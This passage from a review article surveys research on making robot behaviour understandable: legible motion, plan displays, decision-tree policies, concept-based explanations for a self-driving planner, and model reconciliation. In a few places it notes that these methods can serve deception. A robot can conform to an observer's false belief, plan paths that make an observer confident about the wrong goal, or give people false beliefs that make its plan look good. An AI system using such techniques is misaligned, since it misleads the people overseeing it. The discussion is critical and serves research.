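The legibility formula can't represent the belief that the dot was heading for neither goal, because it divides all the probability between the goals on the list. Real observers seldom know all of a robot's possible goals. A visitor who sees a hospital robot turn into a side corridor may not know there is a charging station at the end.

Research on explicability had a different gap. It usually assumed that the observer has a single set of beliefs about the robot, and measured how far the robot's plan was from the nearest plan that would make sense given those beliefs:

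distance = δ(actual plan, nearest expected plan).

The distance δ can be, for example, the difference in cost. Suppose a nurse believes that the short corridor is clear and expects the hospital robot to take it, at a cost of 40. If the robot takes the long corridor at a cost of 70, the distance is 30. A smaller distance means a more explicable plan.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, combine the three measures in one framework. They assume that the observer considers several possible models of the robot, each with its own goal and abilities, and also allows for an "unknown" model. The unknown model represents the possibility that the robot has broken down or is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. It gives every behaviour the same small likelihood, and the observer initially considers it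 less probable than the others. After seeing part of the robot's behaviour, the observer updates the probability of each model. Up to a constant factor,

- explicability is the total probability of all the models except the unknown one;
- legibility is the total probability of the known models that have the robot's true goal;
- predictability is the probability that the observer assigns to what the robot will actually do next.

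Predictability here therefore means how easily someone can predict the rest of a plan after seeing its start, whereas Dragan and colleagues score a whole movement against what someone expected before it began. By this definition, a robot that begins strangely but then has only one way to continue is easy to predict from that point on, even if nobody knows what it is trying to do.

The example of the two cups can show the effect of the unknown model. Suppose the observer gives "something else" a constant weight of 0.05, alongside the weights for the two cups. The table adds a very wide path with a cost of 9 so far and a remaining cost of 7 to the left cup or 10 to the right cup.

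| | Direct path | Curved path | Very wide path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the left cup, if it must be one of the cups | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the left cup, if it could be something else | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Explicability | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The modest curve still helps the observer, but the very wide path now suggests that the arm isn't reaching for either cup. In this framework, legibility can't exceed explicability, because the models that count towards legibility are a subset of those that count towards explicability. A robot therefore can't make its goal clear by behaving in a way that makes no sense to the observer.

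Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with pictures of an office robot whose possible tasks included fetching coffee or mail. They told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and put a plant and a bin in the pictures without mentioning them. One group saw a roundabout path from which the robot could no longer reach the mail, so under the older legibility formula the path would be strong evidence for coffee. But 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was fetching neither. Of the 31 people who saw a more natural path, 28 correctly chose coffee. The difference is large, but it might have been smaller in a bare room, because the plant and the bin gave people other destinations to consider.

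In a second experiment, the same researchers found that surprise also depends on what else the robot could have done. Twenty-two people saw the same detour on two maps and rated how surprising it was from 0 to 10. They gave it 8.2 on the map with more alternative routes and 7.6 on the other. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it makes sense that a detour seems odder when the robot has passed up several better options.

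### Walking towards a robot

People watching a video of a robot can take their time and have nothing to do but guess. People who meet a robot in a corridor have to keep walking, and they need to know which side it will pass on but may not care where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested whether a robot's movement should signal its destination or its passing side.

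Forty-five people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot. One used its movement to signal its destination, and another to signal a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random. Two chose the passing side to suit the person's movement. One of these, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever side the robot and the person seemed to be settling on. The fifth version had no legibility term in its planner and tried only to reach its destination safely.

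The researchers calculated when the person and the robot had settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart, measured as the time before their closest approach. They also estimated how much the robot contributed to avoiding a collision.

| Version of the robot | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
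| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Signals a random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Signals a side that suits the person | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |

Signalling the destination did not help, as one might expect in a hallway where everyone could see where the robot was going. When the robot signalled a side, the encounter was settled about a second earlier than when it signalled nothing. People also changed speed less abruptly when the robot signalled a side.

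It is harder to say how much of this benefit came from understanding. The robots that settled encounters early also did more of the avoiding, so people may have walked more easily because the robot got out of their way. The version that chose a side at random is the most informative, because it ignored what the person was doing and still did much better than the version with no legibility. But it also steered to one side, so it too may have helped by getting out of the way. When the researchers asked people whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. That question may have been a poor fit, because it was about the robot's destination and not the side on which it would pass.

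In a second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. This study used the two robots that adapted to the participants and the one with no legibility. Goyal and colleagues model inattention with a number λ that divides every cost in the formula. If λ is 3, the probability that the curved path gives the left cup in the two-cup example falls from 0.82 to 0.62. For a completely inattentive observer, it would stay at 0.50. Under this model, distraction should weaken the effect of legible movement. The researchers, however, predicted that legible movement would help distracted people even more, because they would have a greater need for clear signals.

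There was no evidence that distraction changed the effect. Encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the other adaptive robot and 0.81 seconds with no legibility. All three times were longer than in the first study, perhaps partly because distracted people walked more slowly. However, their ratings no longer differed between the robots. People may respond to a robot's movement without thinking about it much, which would help them pass safely but wouldn't amount to understanding why the robot moved that way.

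### Correcting a robot that is about to make a mistake

A supervisor who can see early where a robot is heading should be able to correct it sooner. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people and a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Its movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, and ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of success rate and movement type.

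The researchers found no evidence that legible movement led people to correct the robot earlier or to judge more accurately whether it needed correcting. With the more competent robot, people first stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds when its movement was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable.

The robot's competence made more difference. People failed to make 11% of the necessary corrections with the less competent robot and 3% with the more competent one. They made more unnecessary corrections to the more competent robot, 10% against 2%. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

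With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from legibility. The kind of mistake may also matter, because in half of the planned failures the arm was going to put the shape down near the correct hole instead of in it. Legible movement can show which hole the arm is heading for, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a hole from a spot right beside it.

Legibility seems to have worked better in some other shared tasks. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that legible and predictable movement improved task performance and increased trust and comfort when people worked with a robot. Newer planning methods often lack such evidence. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, can set a robot's movement anywhere between ambiguous and highly legible, but they have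 tested this only in simulation, with formulas in place of human observers.

### How much of the cause can movement show?

A goal can be an actual cause of what a robot does, so an observer who infers the goal correctly has understood part of the cause. In this respect, legible movement meets Miller's definition without a written or spoken explanation.

But legible movement mostly shows what the robot's action is for. If the hospital robot swings out early and plainly towards the long corridor, the nurse can tell sooner which way it is going, and may correctly infer that it is still heading for the ward. The nurse can't tell from the movement that dirt on the scanner turned on the blocked flag, because a robot with a clean scanner and a real trolley in its way would move identically. Similarly, an arm that mistakes a full cup for an empty one can reach for it legibly. Someone watching may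 be able to stop it in time, but still won't know why it chose that cup.

Stopping and hesitating are even less informative. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) notes that hesitation may reflect caution, giving way, replanning or a failure. When the delivery robot halts in an empty corridor, an observer has no direction of movement to infer anything from.

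Legible movement can make a robot's goal clearer but the cause of its path harder to understand. For example, an arm may reach for a cup in a wide curve because its planner exaggerates movements to help observers see its goal. Someone who doesn't know this may wonder why the arm didn't go straight to the cup, and might reasonably conclude that it was avoiding an obstacle.

Explicability has a more serious limitation, because a robot can achieve it by conforming to a false belief. If a nurse wrongly thinks the hospital robot can't use the lift, and it takes a long ramp to avoid surprising her, she will find its behaviour natural and keep her false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can count as deception, and compare it to a white lie. Legibility can mislead people too. Yammanuru and colleagues use the same score to plan paths that make an unfriendly observer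 confident about the wrong goal.

In most experiments in this area, researchers asked people to name the robot's goal or rate their own surprise, or measured how people walked and when they stepped in. To find out whether movement helps people understand causes, researchers would also have to ask participants why the robot chose that goal or route over another, and include cases in which a faulty sensor caused the choice.

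## Can a robot be built so that its decisions can be read directly?

Someone watching the hospital robot turn into the long corridor can't see that its blocked flag is on, but the builders could show that flag on a screen. More generally, they can make a robot's decisions pass through parts a person can follow, and let people see those parts as they run. Programmers can write such parts by hand, copy them from a trained network or insert them into the network.

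### Watching a plan run

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (*Improving Robot Transparency*, 2017) tested a hand-written plan on R5, a small tracked robot that roams a pen looking for people. R5 has six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that sets it off. Sleep temporarily shuts the robot down to save its battery. Emergency Avoid makes it back away from a close obstacle, and Detect Human starts a routine of movements and coloured lights when a sensor picks up body heat. The researchers' software drew this plan as a diagram and lit up each part as the robot used it.

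In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them also saw the diagram. In another, 55 adult visitors to a science centre watched the real robot. Some saw the diagram on a screen, and the others watched with the screen off. Nobody explained the diagram. Participants then answered questions in their own words, such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. A researcher who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the answers for accuracy, up to a total of 6.

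| | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Real robot | 1.89 | 3.52 |

The gain is large, and it was measured by testing what people knew rather than by asking for ratings. Some of it may come simply from reading the labels, since anyone who sees "Detect Human" can guess what the robot is for. Many people who saw the diagram still understood the robot poorly. One participant with a technical degree thought it was making a 3D map and might throw something into a bucket. Few people worked out why the robot made long pauses, either. In the video experiment, the diagram highlighted "Sleep" during each pause, but only one viewer gave this as the reason, perhaps partly because the question was ambiguous.

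People's sense of their own understanding didn't closely match their scores. With the real robot, 89% of those who saw the diagram said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of those who didn't see it. With the video, the figures were 74% and 68%, although accuracy had risen almost as much as with the real robot.

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019), Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues moved the diagram to a phone app that overlays it on the camera's view of the robot. In a study of 45 people, those with the app rated the robot as livelier (4.14 against 3.30 out of 5) and friendlier than those without it did. Of the 20 app users who answered, 17 said they would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app. The researchers also concluded that the app improved understanding, but they based this on a few randomly chosen answers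 from each group and gave no scores. One app user whose answer they printed thought that R5 was "occasionally taking pictures", and so did someone without the app.

Knowing how a robot works may also help people use it successfully. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, 2021) found that visual programming, in which people arrange graphical elements instead of writing code, improved their knowledge of a robot's control system. People who knew more were significantly better at reaching the goal of the interaction, though skill with robots might well explain both their knowledge and their success.

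A newer system, *SHRIMP* (2026), lets people see and edit the steps a robot has planned for household jobs such as setting a table. Participants rated it significantly more transparent than a version that hid the plan, and 19 of them said seeing the steps helped them understand it. One used the list to work out how to describe a step better in the next instruction. These are opinions about transparency, and because people could edit the plan as well as see it, the study can't show how much the display alone contributed.

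### Copying a network into a tree

R5's plan is readable because people wrote it. When a network has learned a policy from data, someone first has to turn that policy into a readable form. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that copies a network's policy into a decision tree:

1. Engineers train a network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.
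2. The network acts for a while, and a program records each situation along with the network's action.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
4. The tree takes control. Its mistakes lead it into situations that the network would have avoided, so the program looks up what the network would do in them and adds this to the records.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 and keeps the best of the resulting trees.

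An older method called DAGGER already worked in roughly this way. VIPER adds a weight for each situation *s*, so that the tree learns most from the situations where a mistake would be costly:

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the network chooses every action, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if the robot first takes action *a* and the network chooses the rest. The minimum is the total for the worst action. If a robot at the top of a staircase can expect a reward of 100 if it turns and 0 if it drives on, the weight is 100. In an open hall, where going left is worth 100 and going right 98, the weight is only 2. The program therefore picks the staircase 50 times as often as the hall when it draws examples for the tree.

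Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks. For Pong, however, the tree received the positions of the ball and paddles, not the pixels on the screen.

The researchers wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. When they checked the tree for the simplified game, they found a case in which it missed the ball. After making the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree would never lose. They didn't test whether people could follow the trees.

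No one can take in 1,000 nodes at once, but each decision uses only one path through the tree. If the tree branches evenly, that path contains about nine questions. An answer on the path is not necessarily a cause of the decision. For example, the first question in the hospital robot's tree might be whether the load is heavy, and the next question, on both branches, whether the blocked flag is on. The path for one detour is then "heavy load, flag on, long corridor". The load is not a cause, because a light load would have led to the same question and the same corridor. To find the causes, the reader has to look at the neighbouring branches too.

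Later researchers have questioned how good VIPER's trees are. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* reported trees about ten times smaller than DAGGER's. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the two methods on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees of the same size performed about equally well with or without VIPER's weights. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic problem, that a copied tree performs poorly if the network's policy is hard to express as a tree.

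A tree copied from a network must also control the robot. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree may give the same answers for different reasons, as Rudin warns.

### Training a tree to drive

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, avoided copying by training the tree itself. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a yes-or-no question can't change by a tiny amount. Researchers had therefore used soft trees, in which each node gives a probability of "yes":

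*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*w* · *x* − *b*))).

The vector *x* contains everything the car measures, *w* is the weight given to each measurement, *b* is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the answer switches from no to yes. A soft tree is hard to read because every node mixes all the measurements and every branch contributes to the action. To make it readable after training, researchers would keep only the measurement with the largest weight in each node and turn the node's probability into a yes or no.

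The conversion changes the policy. Suppose a node gives a weight of 0.9 to the gap to the car ahead and 0.8 to the car's own speed. The conversion drops the speed, although its weight was almost as large, so the readable tree may brake at different times from the original tree that earned the rewards.

Paleja and colleagues do the conversion during training, so the policy that earns the rewards is already the readable tree. Each path ends in a short formula for a continuous action, such as how hard to accelerate or how far to turn the wheel. An engineer can limit the formula to one or two measurements.

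They tested the trees on six tasks, four of them in driving. The trees performed at least as well as the comparison methods, and up to 33% better in the driving tasks. They also had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. The researchers also demonstrated the trees on 14 small robot cars. These results support Rudin's view that readable models can perform well, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements rather than raw camera images.

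Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the work in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. They trained trees on simulated stretches of two American highways and asked 34 people to compare a tree with a neural network. People rated the tree as easier to work through, quicker to check and more interpretable. But hardly anyone can work through a neural network by hand, so a tree could be easier than that and still be too complicated for a driver to use on the road.

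### Named concepts inside a driving network

Most self-driving companies are unlikely to replace their networks with decision trees. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in *Nature* in September, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) instead modified a network that already worked, and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, seven of the nine authors work for the self-driving company Motional, including its chief executive, so the company has a clear interest in the outcome.

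The original planner works in five steps:

1. The perception software describes the scene as a list of objects, such as vehicles and their positions.
2. The planner generates 146 candidate trajectories.
3. For each candidate, a network combines the trajectory and the scene into a long list of numbers, *z*.
4. A final layer, *R*, turns *z* into a single score for how closely the trajectory resembles human driving.
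5. The planner chooses the trajectory with the highest score.

The network learned its scoring from 80 hours of expert driving. An engineer can inspect *z*, but the numbers in it have no names.

Kenny and colleagues removed the final layer and put two smaller networks in its place. The first, *C*, turns *z* into scores for eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version. The second, *R*′, sees only the concept scores and uses them to score the trajectory:

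original score = *R*(*z*)

CW-Net score = *R*′(*C*(*z*)).

The concepts describe either the car's own movement, such as turning left or driving slowly, or its surroundings, such as being at an intersection or close to another vehicle or a cyclist. The researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged and trained the two new parts together. *C* learned to match labels for the concepts that applied to each scene, and the whole system learned to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. The method therefore needs the planner's original training data, with labels for every concept.

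A made-up case shows how a concept can determine a decision. Suppose there are only two candidates, one that stops and one that drives on, and *C* gives both the same score *a* for "approaching stopped vehicle". Suppose *R*′ has learned to score stopping at *a* and driving on at 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.9, stopping wins by 0.9 to 0.1. If *a* had been 0.1, driving on would have won by the same margin. The concept score is therefore an actual cause of the stop in Halpern and Pearl's sense, even if there is no stopped vehicle on the road.

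In simulations based on a large collection of recorded drives, CW-Net's driving differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. When the original planner started from a standstill, it covered 74% of the distance that human drivers did and avoided collisions in 81% of cases. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article on Motional's website, Tomov (2026) describes it as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". Its mistakes make it useful for testing explanations, but CW-Net may be less useful with a planner that rarely makes mistakes.

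### Three surprises on a test track

The researchers then ran CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. A screen showed the concept scores for the chosen trajectory as percentages. The researchers planned only the outline of each day and studied whatever surprises came up.

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", which means within 3 metres. The driver moved the car further from a row of parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off. This suggests that the parked cars caused the stops, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else.

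However, the test is weak evidence for CW-Net's main design because the car ran a different version. In that version, the concept classifier worked alongside the original final layer instead of replacing it. The original layer chose the trajectory, so the concept scores had no effect on the car. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version's explanations may be less faithful.

At another spot, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar rise in the score. This is the best evidence from the track that CW-Net can correct a driver's mistaken belief, because the main design was in control this time and removing the cone showed that the stop didn't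 depend on it.

The screen alone could not have ruled out the cone, because the eight-concept version that the researchers used in both tests had no concept for a traffic cone or a pick-up zone. Neither of the driver's theories could have appeared on the screen, even if it had been right. Like "the blocked flag was on", the explanation also identifies a state of the software that led to the stop, but not what in the scene produced that state. An engineer would still have to find that cause, as with the dirt on the scanner.

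In the last case, the car stopped safely every time it approached a cyclist, yet the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the low score and gradually became more careful, switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the rider, and the car stopped only because a separate backup system brakes when a collision is imminent.

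Someone who had watched only the car's behaviour would probably have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists. The low score gave the driver a useful reason to doubt this, but it did not show why the car had stopped. The score would have been the same if the planner had registered the cyclist and only the concept classifier had missed it. The engineers had to examine the rest of the car to find out whether the planner had missed the cyclist too.

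### How faithful are the concepts?

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations "causally faithful" because the concept scores are the only input to the new scorer, *R*′. In the main design, no other information about a trajectory can reach *R*′, so the concept scores must produce the choice.

Tomov makes a broader claim: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test in the same article is a counterexample, because the backup system braked the car. The concepts explain how the planner ranks its candidates, but not what the backup system does or why a particular trajectory was missing from the 146 candidates.

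A harder problem is that the classifier often applies a concept's name to scenes it doesn't fit. On scenes kept out of training, its precision averaged 23%, meaning that fewer than a quarter of its positive answers were correct. Its recall averaged 77%, so it found about three-quarters of the cases in which a concept applied. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.31. It was 0.82 for driving slowly and close to zero for cyclists.

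Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly detected concept can be useful, because it may show that the planner itself can't recognise something. The cyclist test supports this. But if a driver sees "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" on an empty road, the planner may have mistaken something for a stopped vehicle, or the score may measure something other than its label, and the driver can't tell which.

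A concept score can also carry information beyond what its name describes. In the version with ten concepts, "fast" covers every speed above 2 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog. Two candidates at 5 and 15 metres per second are both "fast", and if they follow the same road, the other named concepts may be identical too. A scorer that received only a yes or no for each concept couldn't then tell them apart. A planner constantly has to make such choices, and CW-Net's choices nearly match the original planner's.

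The likely explanation is that the exact scores differ. If one candidate scores 0.97 for "fast" and the other 0.99, *R*′ can learn to use the difference as a measure of speed, or of anything else that helps it imitate the original planner. The driver would see two almost identical percentages. The scores would still cause the choice, but their names would not explain it. Engineers could check this by rounding every score to yes or no and measuring how much worse the car drives. Some loss would be reasonable, since a planner should respond to uncertainty, but a large loss would suggest that the scores carry hidden information.

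The screen also omits part of a contrastive explanation, because it shows concept scores only for the trajectory the planner chose. A driver who asks why the car stopped rather than driving on needs the scores for driving on too. Even with both sets, the driver would not know how *R*′ weighs them, because *R*′ is itself a small neural network.

### What people learned from CW-Net

Kenny and colleagues also tested the explanations in two online studies that asked people to predict what the car would do. In one, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three surprises on the track. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behavior, predicted what it would do if something were different, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same recordings with CW-Net's explanations and answered again.

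Beliefs about the reason improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. The researchers counted someone as improving if they switched to the right reason, became surer of it or became less sure of the wrong one, so these totals include people who never changed their answer. People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions. The study had no comparison group that watched the recordings twice without explanations. Participants had only two reasons to choose from, so a screen that showed a high score for "close to another vehicle" made the right choice fairly obvious.

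The larger study did have a comparison group. The researchers recorded scenes on public roads in Las Vegas and showed them to 99 people online. Six of the recordings showed surprising behaviour, such as stopping for no visible reason, and six showed ordinary driving. About half the participants saw the concept scores, while the rest saw the car's speed and steering. After each recording, participants answered six yes-or-no questions. Four were about what the car was taking in (perception), one was about why it was acting as it did (comprehension), and one was about what it would do in a different situation (projection).

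The table gives the effect of the explanations in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Positive numbers mean people who saw the concept scores did better.

| | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three effects for surprising events were statistically significant. The effect on perception was larger than the effect on projection, but it is less impressive because the screen more or less displayed the answers. The effect on projection matters most here, because people couldn't simply read those answers off the screen. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.61 means about 73% of the people who saw the explanations did better than the average person who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01, so the true benefit could be small or large.

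For ordinary events, Kenny and colleagues report no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the effect on comprehension was −0.51, which for groups of this size corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.01 and would be significant if it were the only comparison. The explanations may have made people worse at saying why the car was driving normally, perhaps because an inaccurate concept score gave them a false reason. A follow-up study should check this, since drivers spend most of a journey in ordinary traffic.

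The recordings are also limited because, for safety reasons, a person drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers selected scenes in which the driving happened to resemble what the planner did in surprising situations. So when a question was about why the car stopped, the real cause was the human driver. The study shows that people can learn to read CW-Net's output and predict a car that fits it, but not how well they would predict a car that CW-Net was driving through a city.

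Kenny and colleagues expect that the method could also work with other kinds of network, including vision-language-action models. But the car's planner received a list of objects from the perception software. A robot arm that turns camera images directly into movements has no such list, so someone would have to decide which concepts its movements depend on.

### Hiding the decision and showing the explanation

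HiBRIDGE, the model that Nigro and colleagues built for a robot in group conversations, divides a decision into stages that people can name. At each turn, the robot first decides whether to speak. If it does, one version of the model then chooses whether to address one person or the whole group, whether to start a topic or respond to one, and finally what type of remark to make, such as a question or a statement. The inputs describe how much each person has spoken so far and what happened in the last six turns, including who spoke to whom and how long the silences were.

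The model multiplies the probabilities along each path. If it has a 0.7 probability of addressing the group, then a 0.8 probability of starting a topic, then a 0.6 probability of doing so with a question, the probability of the whole decision is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34. A "flat" version of the model chooses among all ten combinations of addressee and remark in one step.

The stages reduce performance only slightly. On recorded conversations between people and a robot in a shopping mall, the staged model's first choice matched the recorded behaviour 63.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the flat model. Across three collections of conversations, Nigro and colleagues found that the stages had no significant effect on accuracy.

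But the stages are only partly readable. An observer can see that the model chose the group before it chose a question, but a neural network makes each choice. To explain those choices, the researchers fitted a decision tree to imitate each stage and had the language model GPT-5.4 describe the path through each tree in words. The trees are imitations of the kind Rudin criticises, and GPT-5.4 could add its own errors. A different language model writes the robot's sentences, so an observer can tell from the stages that the robot decided to ask the group a question, but not why it asked that particular one.

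In the in-person study, six pairs of people talked to a robot for about three minutes with each version of the model. They rated the staged version's behaviour as more appropriate (4.00 against 3.42 out of 5), but none of the six ratings differed significantly between versions. With 12 participants, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

The online study included a better test of understanding, in which twenty people watched clips that stopped just before the robot spoke. They then read an explanation of its next decision, with the decision hidden, and predicted whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. An explanation that contains the real reasons for a decision should make the decision easier to guess. For comparison, the same people made predictions for other clips without an explanation.

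Neither kind of explanation significantly improved participants' accuracy. When participants saw both explanations of the same decision side by side, they still preferred the staged one in 45 of 80 comparisons and the flat one in 23. They called the two equally good in seven and rejected both in five. Satisfaction ratings were slightly but not significantly higher for the staged explanations, at 3.59 against 3.34.

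Each person saw only two clips with each kind of explanation, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Nigro and colleagues also point out that several remarks can be reasonable at the same moment. For example, if Anna has been silent for a while, the robot might ask her or the whole group a question, and the explanation "Anna has not spoken recently" fits both choices. They suggest that future explanations should give the reason the robot chose one behaviour over another plausible one.

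## Do explanations given by robots help people understand them?

An explanation of why a robot chose one behaviour over another is only useful to someone who was wondering about it. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos covered seven types of situation, from successful interactions to mistakes and tasks the robot couldn't do. Wachowiak writes in *When, What, and How to Explain?* that people want explanations for errors, inabilities and uncertain decisions, among other situations. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people about a robot that helps to clean a kitchen. They wanted explanations when its behaviour was surprising, and preferred concise ones that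 clearly stated the intention behind the confusing action.

A robot that explains itself only when people are surprised will leave some faults unexplained. When the car running CW-Net stopped for a cyclist, its behaviour looked normal, although the planner had missed them.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the fridge. The user doesn't know that a younger brother drank the cold one that morning. They argue that the robot has to estimate what the user expects it to do, compare this with its own plan, and pick out the information that accounts for the difference, because the user couldn't take in an explanation of everything.

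Model reconciliation, the approach that Sreedharan and colleagues develop, turns this into a search. Let π be the robot's plan and *M* the person's beliefs about the robot's task, surroundings and abilities. An explanation *E* is a set of corrections to those beliefs. The robot looks for the smallest *E* for which

cost of π under (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan under (*M* + *E*).

Once the person accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better to them than the robot's. The simplest way to find such corrections is to list every point on which the person and the robot disagree, then try each correction alone, then every pair, and so on.

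Suppose the user also wrongly believes that there is no ice in the freezer. The robot then has to correct both beliefs. If it corrected only the one about the fridge, the user would still expect a drink from the pantry to be warm. If it corrected only the one about the ice, the fridge would still seem quicker. A user who already knows about the ice needs only the correction about the fridge, and neither user needs to hear that the hall light is off. Finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections can take a lot of computing, since 20 disagreements allow more than a million combinations.

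With this method, the hospital robot would tell the nurse that the short corridor is blocked, because this one correction raises her estimate of that corridor's cost from 40 to 140 and makes the long corridor, at 70, the better choice. But the short corridor is empty, so the explanation would replace her true belief with the robot's false one.

The method treats the robot's model as correct, and people may not notice when it isn't. Sakai and Nagai write that people commonly believe robots don't lie and that what robots know is always right. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the same techniques can support deception, since a robot that knows which beliefs would make its plan look good can give people those beliefs even when they are false. Even an honest robot can misjudge what the person believes, and it will then correct a mistake the person hasn't made and leave the actual one uncorrected.

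### Finding what would have changed the action

Causal methods start from the robot's workings instead of the person's beliefs. The robot, or a program attached to it, has a model of how the robot's variables affect one another and changes them one at a time to find out what would have altered the action. Marfil and colleagues list a causal method by Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro that explains failures with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. Marfil and colleagues add that if the robot may have misperceived something, it may need a simulator to re-create the scene and explore what could have happened.

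Building the causal model is often the hard part. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) automates this for robots that run on a behaviour tree, a branching program that the robot works through repeatedly from the top. In some branches the robot does several things in order and stops if one fails, and in others it tries several things until one works. The method derives a causal model from the shape of the tree and information about the robot's situation and each step. It then searches the model for changes that would have led to the outcome the person asks about.

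Suppose a robot needs help with a door, and its tree lets it ask only someone who is within 4 metres and has been in view for at least 2 seconds. A visitor stands 6 metres away for 5 seconds, and the robot gives up. Its user wants to know why it gave up instead of asking the visitor. In the model, lengthening the visitor's stay changes nothing, but moving the visitor to within 4 metres makes the robot ask. The robot can therefore answer that it gave up because the visitor was too far away, and that it would have asked someone closer. If the visitor had also left after one second, neither change alone would have been enough, and a correct answer would have to mention both the distance and the short stay.

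The method gave correct explanations for a wide range of trees, fast enough for use in conversation. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà also tested counterfactual explanations outside the laboratory. They note that most research in this area uses controlled settings and often explanations that researchers have picked by hand. Their robot generated its own explanations during an experiment "in the wild".

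### Sending the question to the right part

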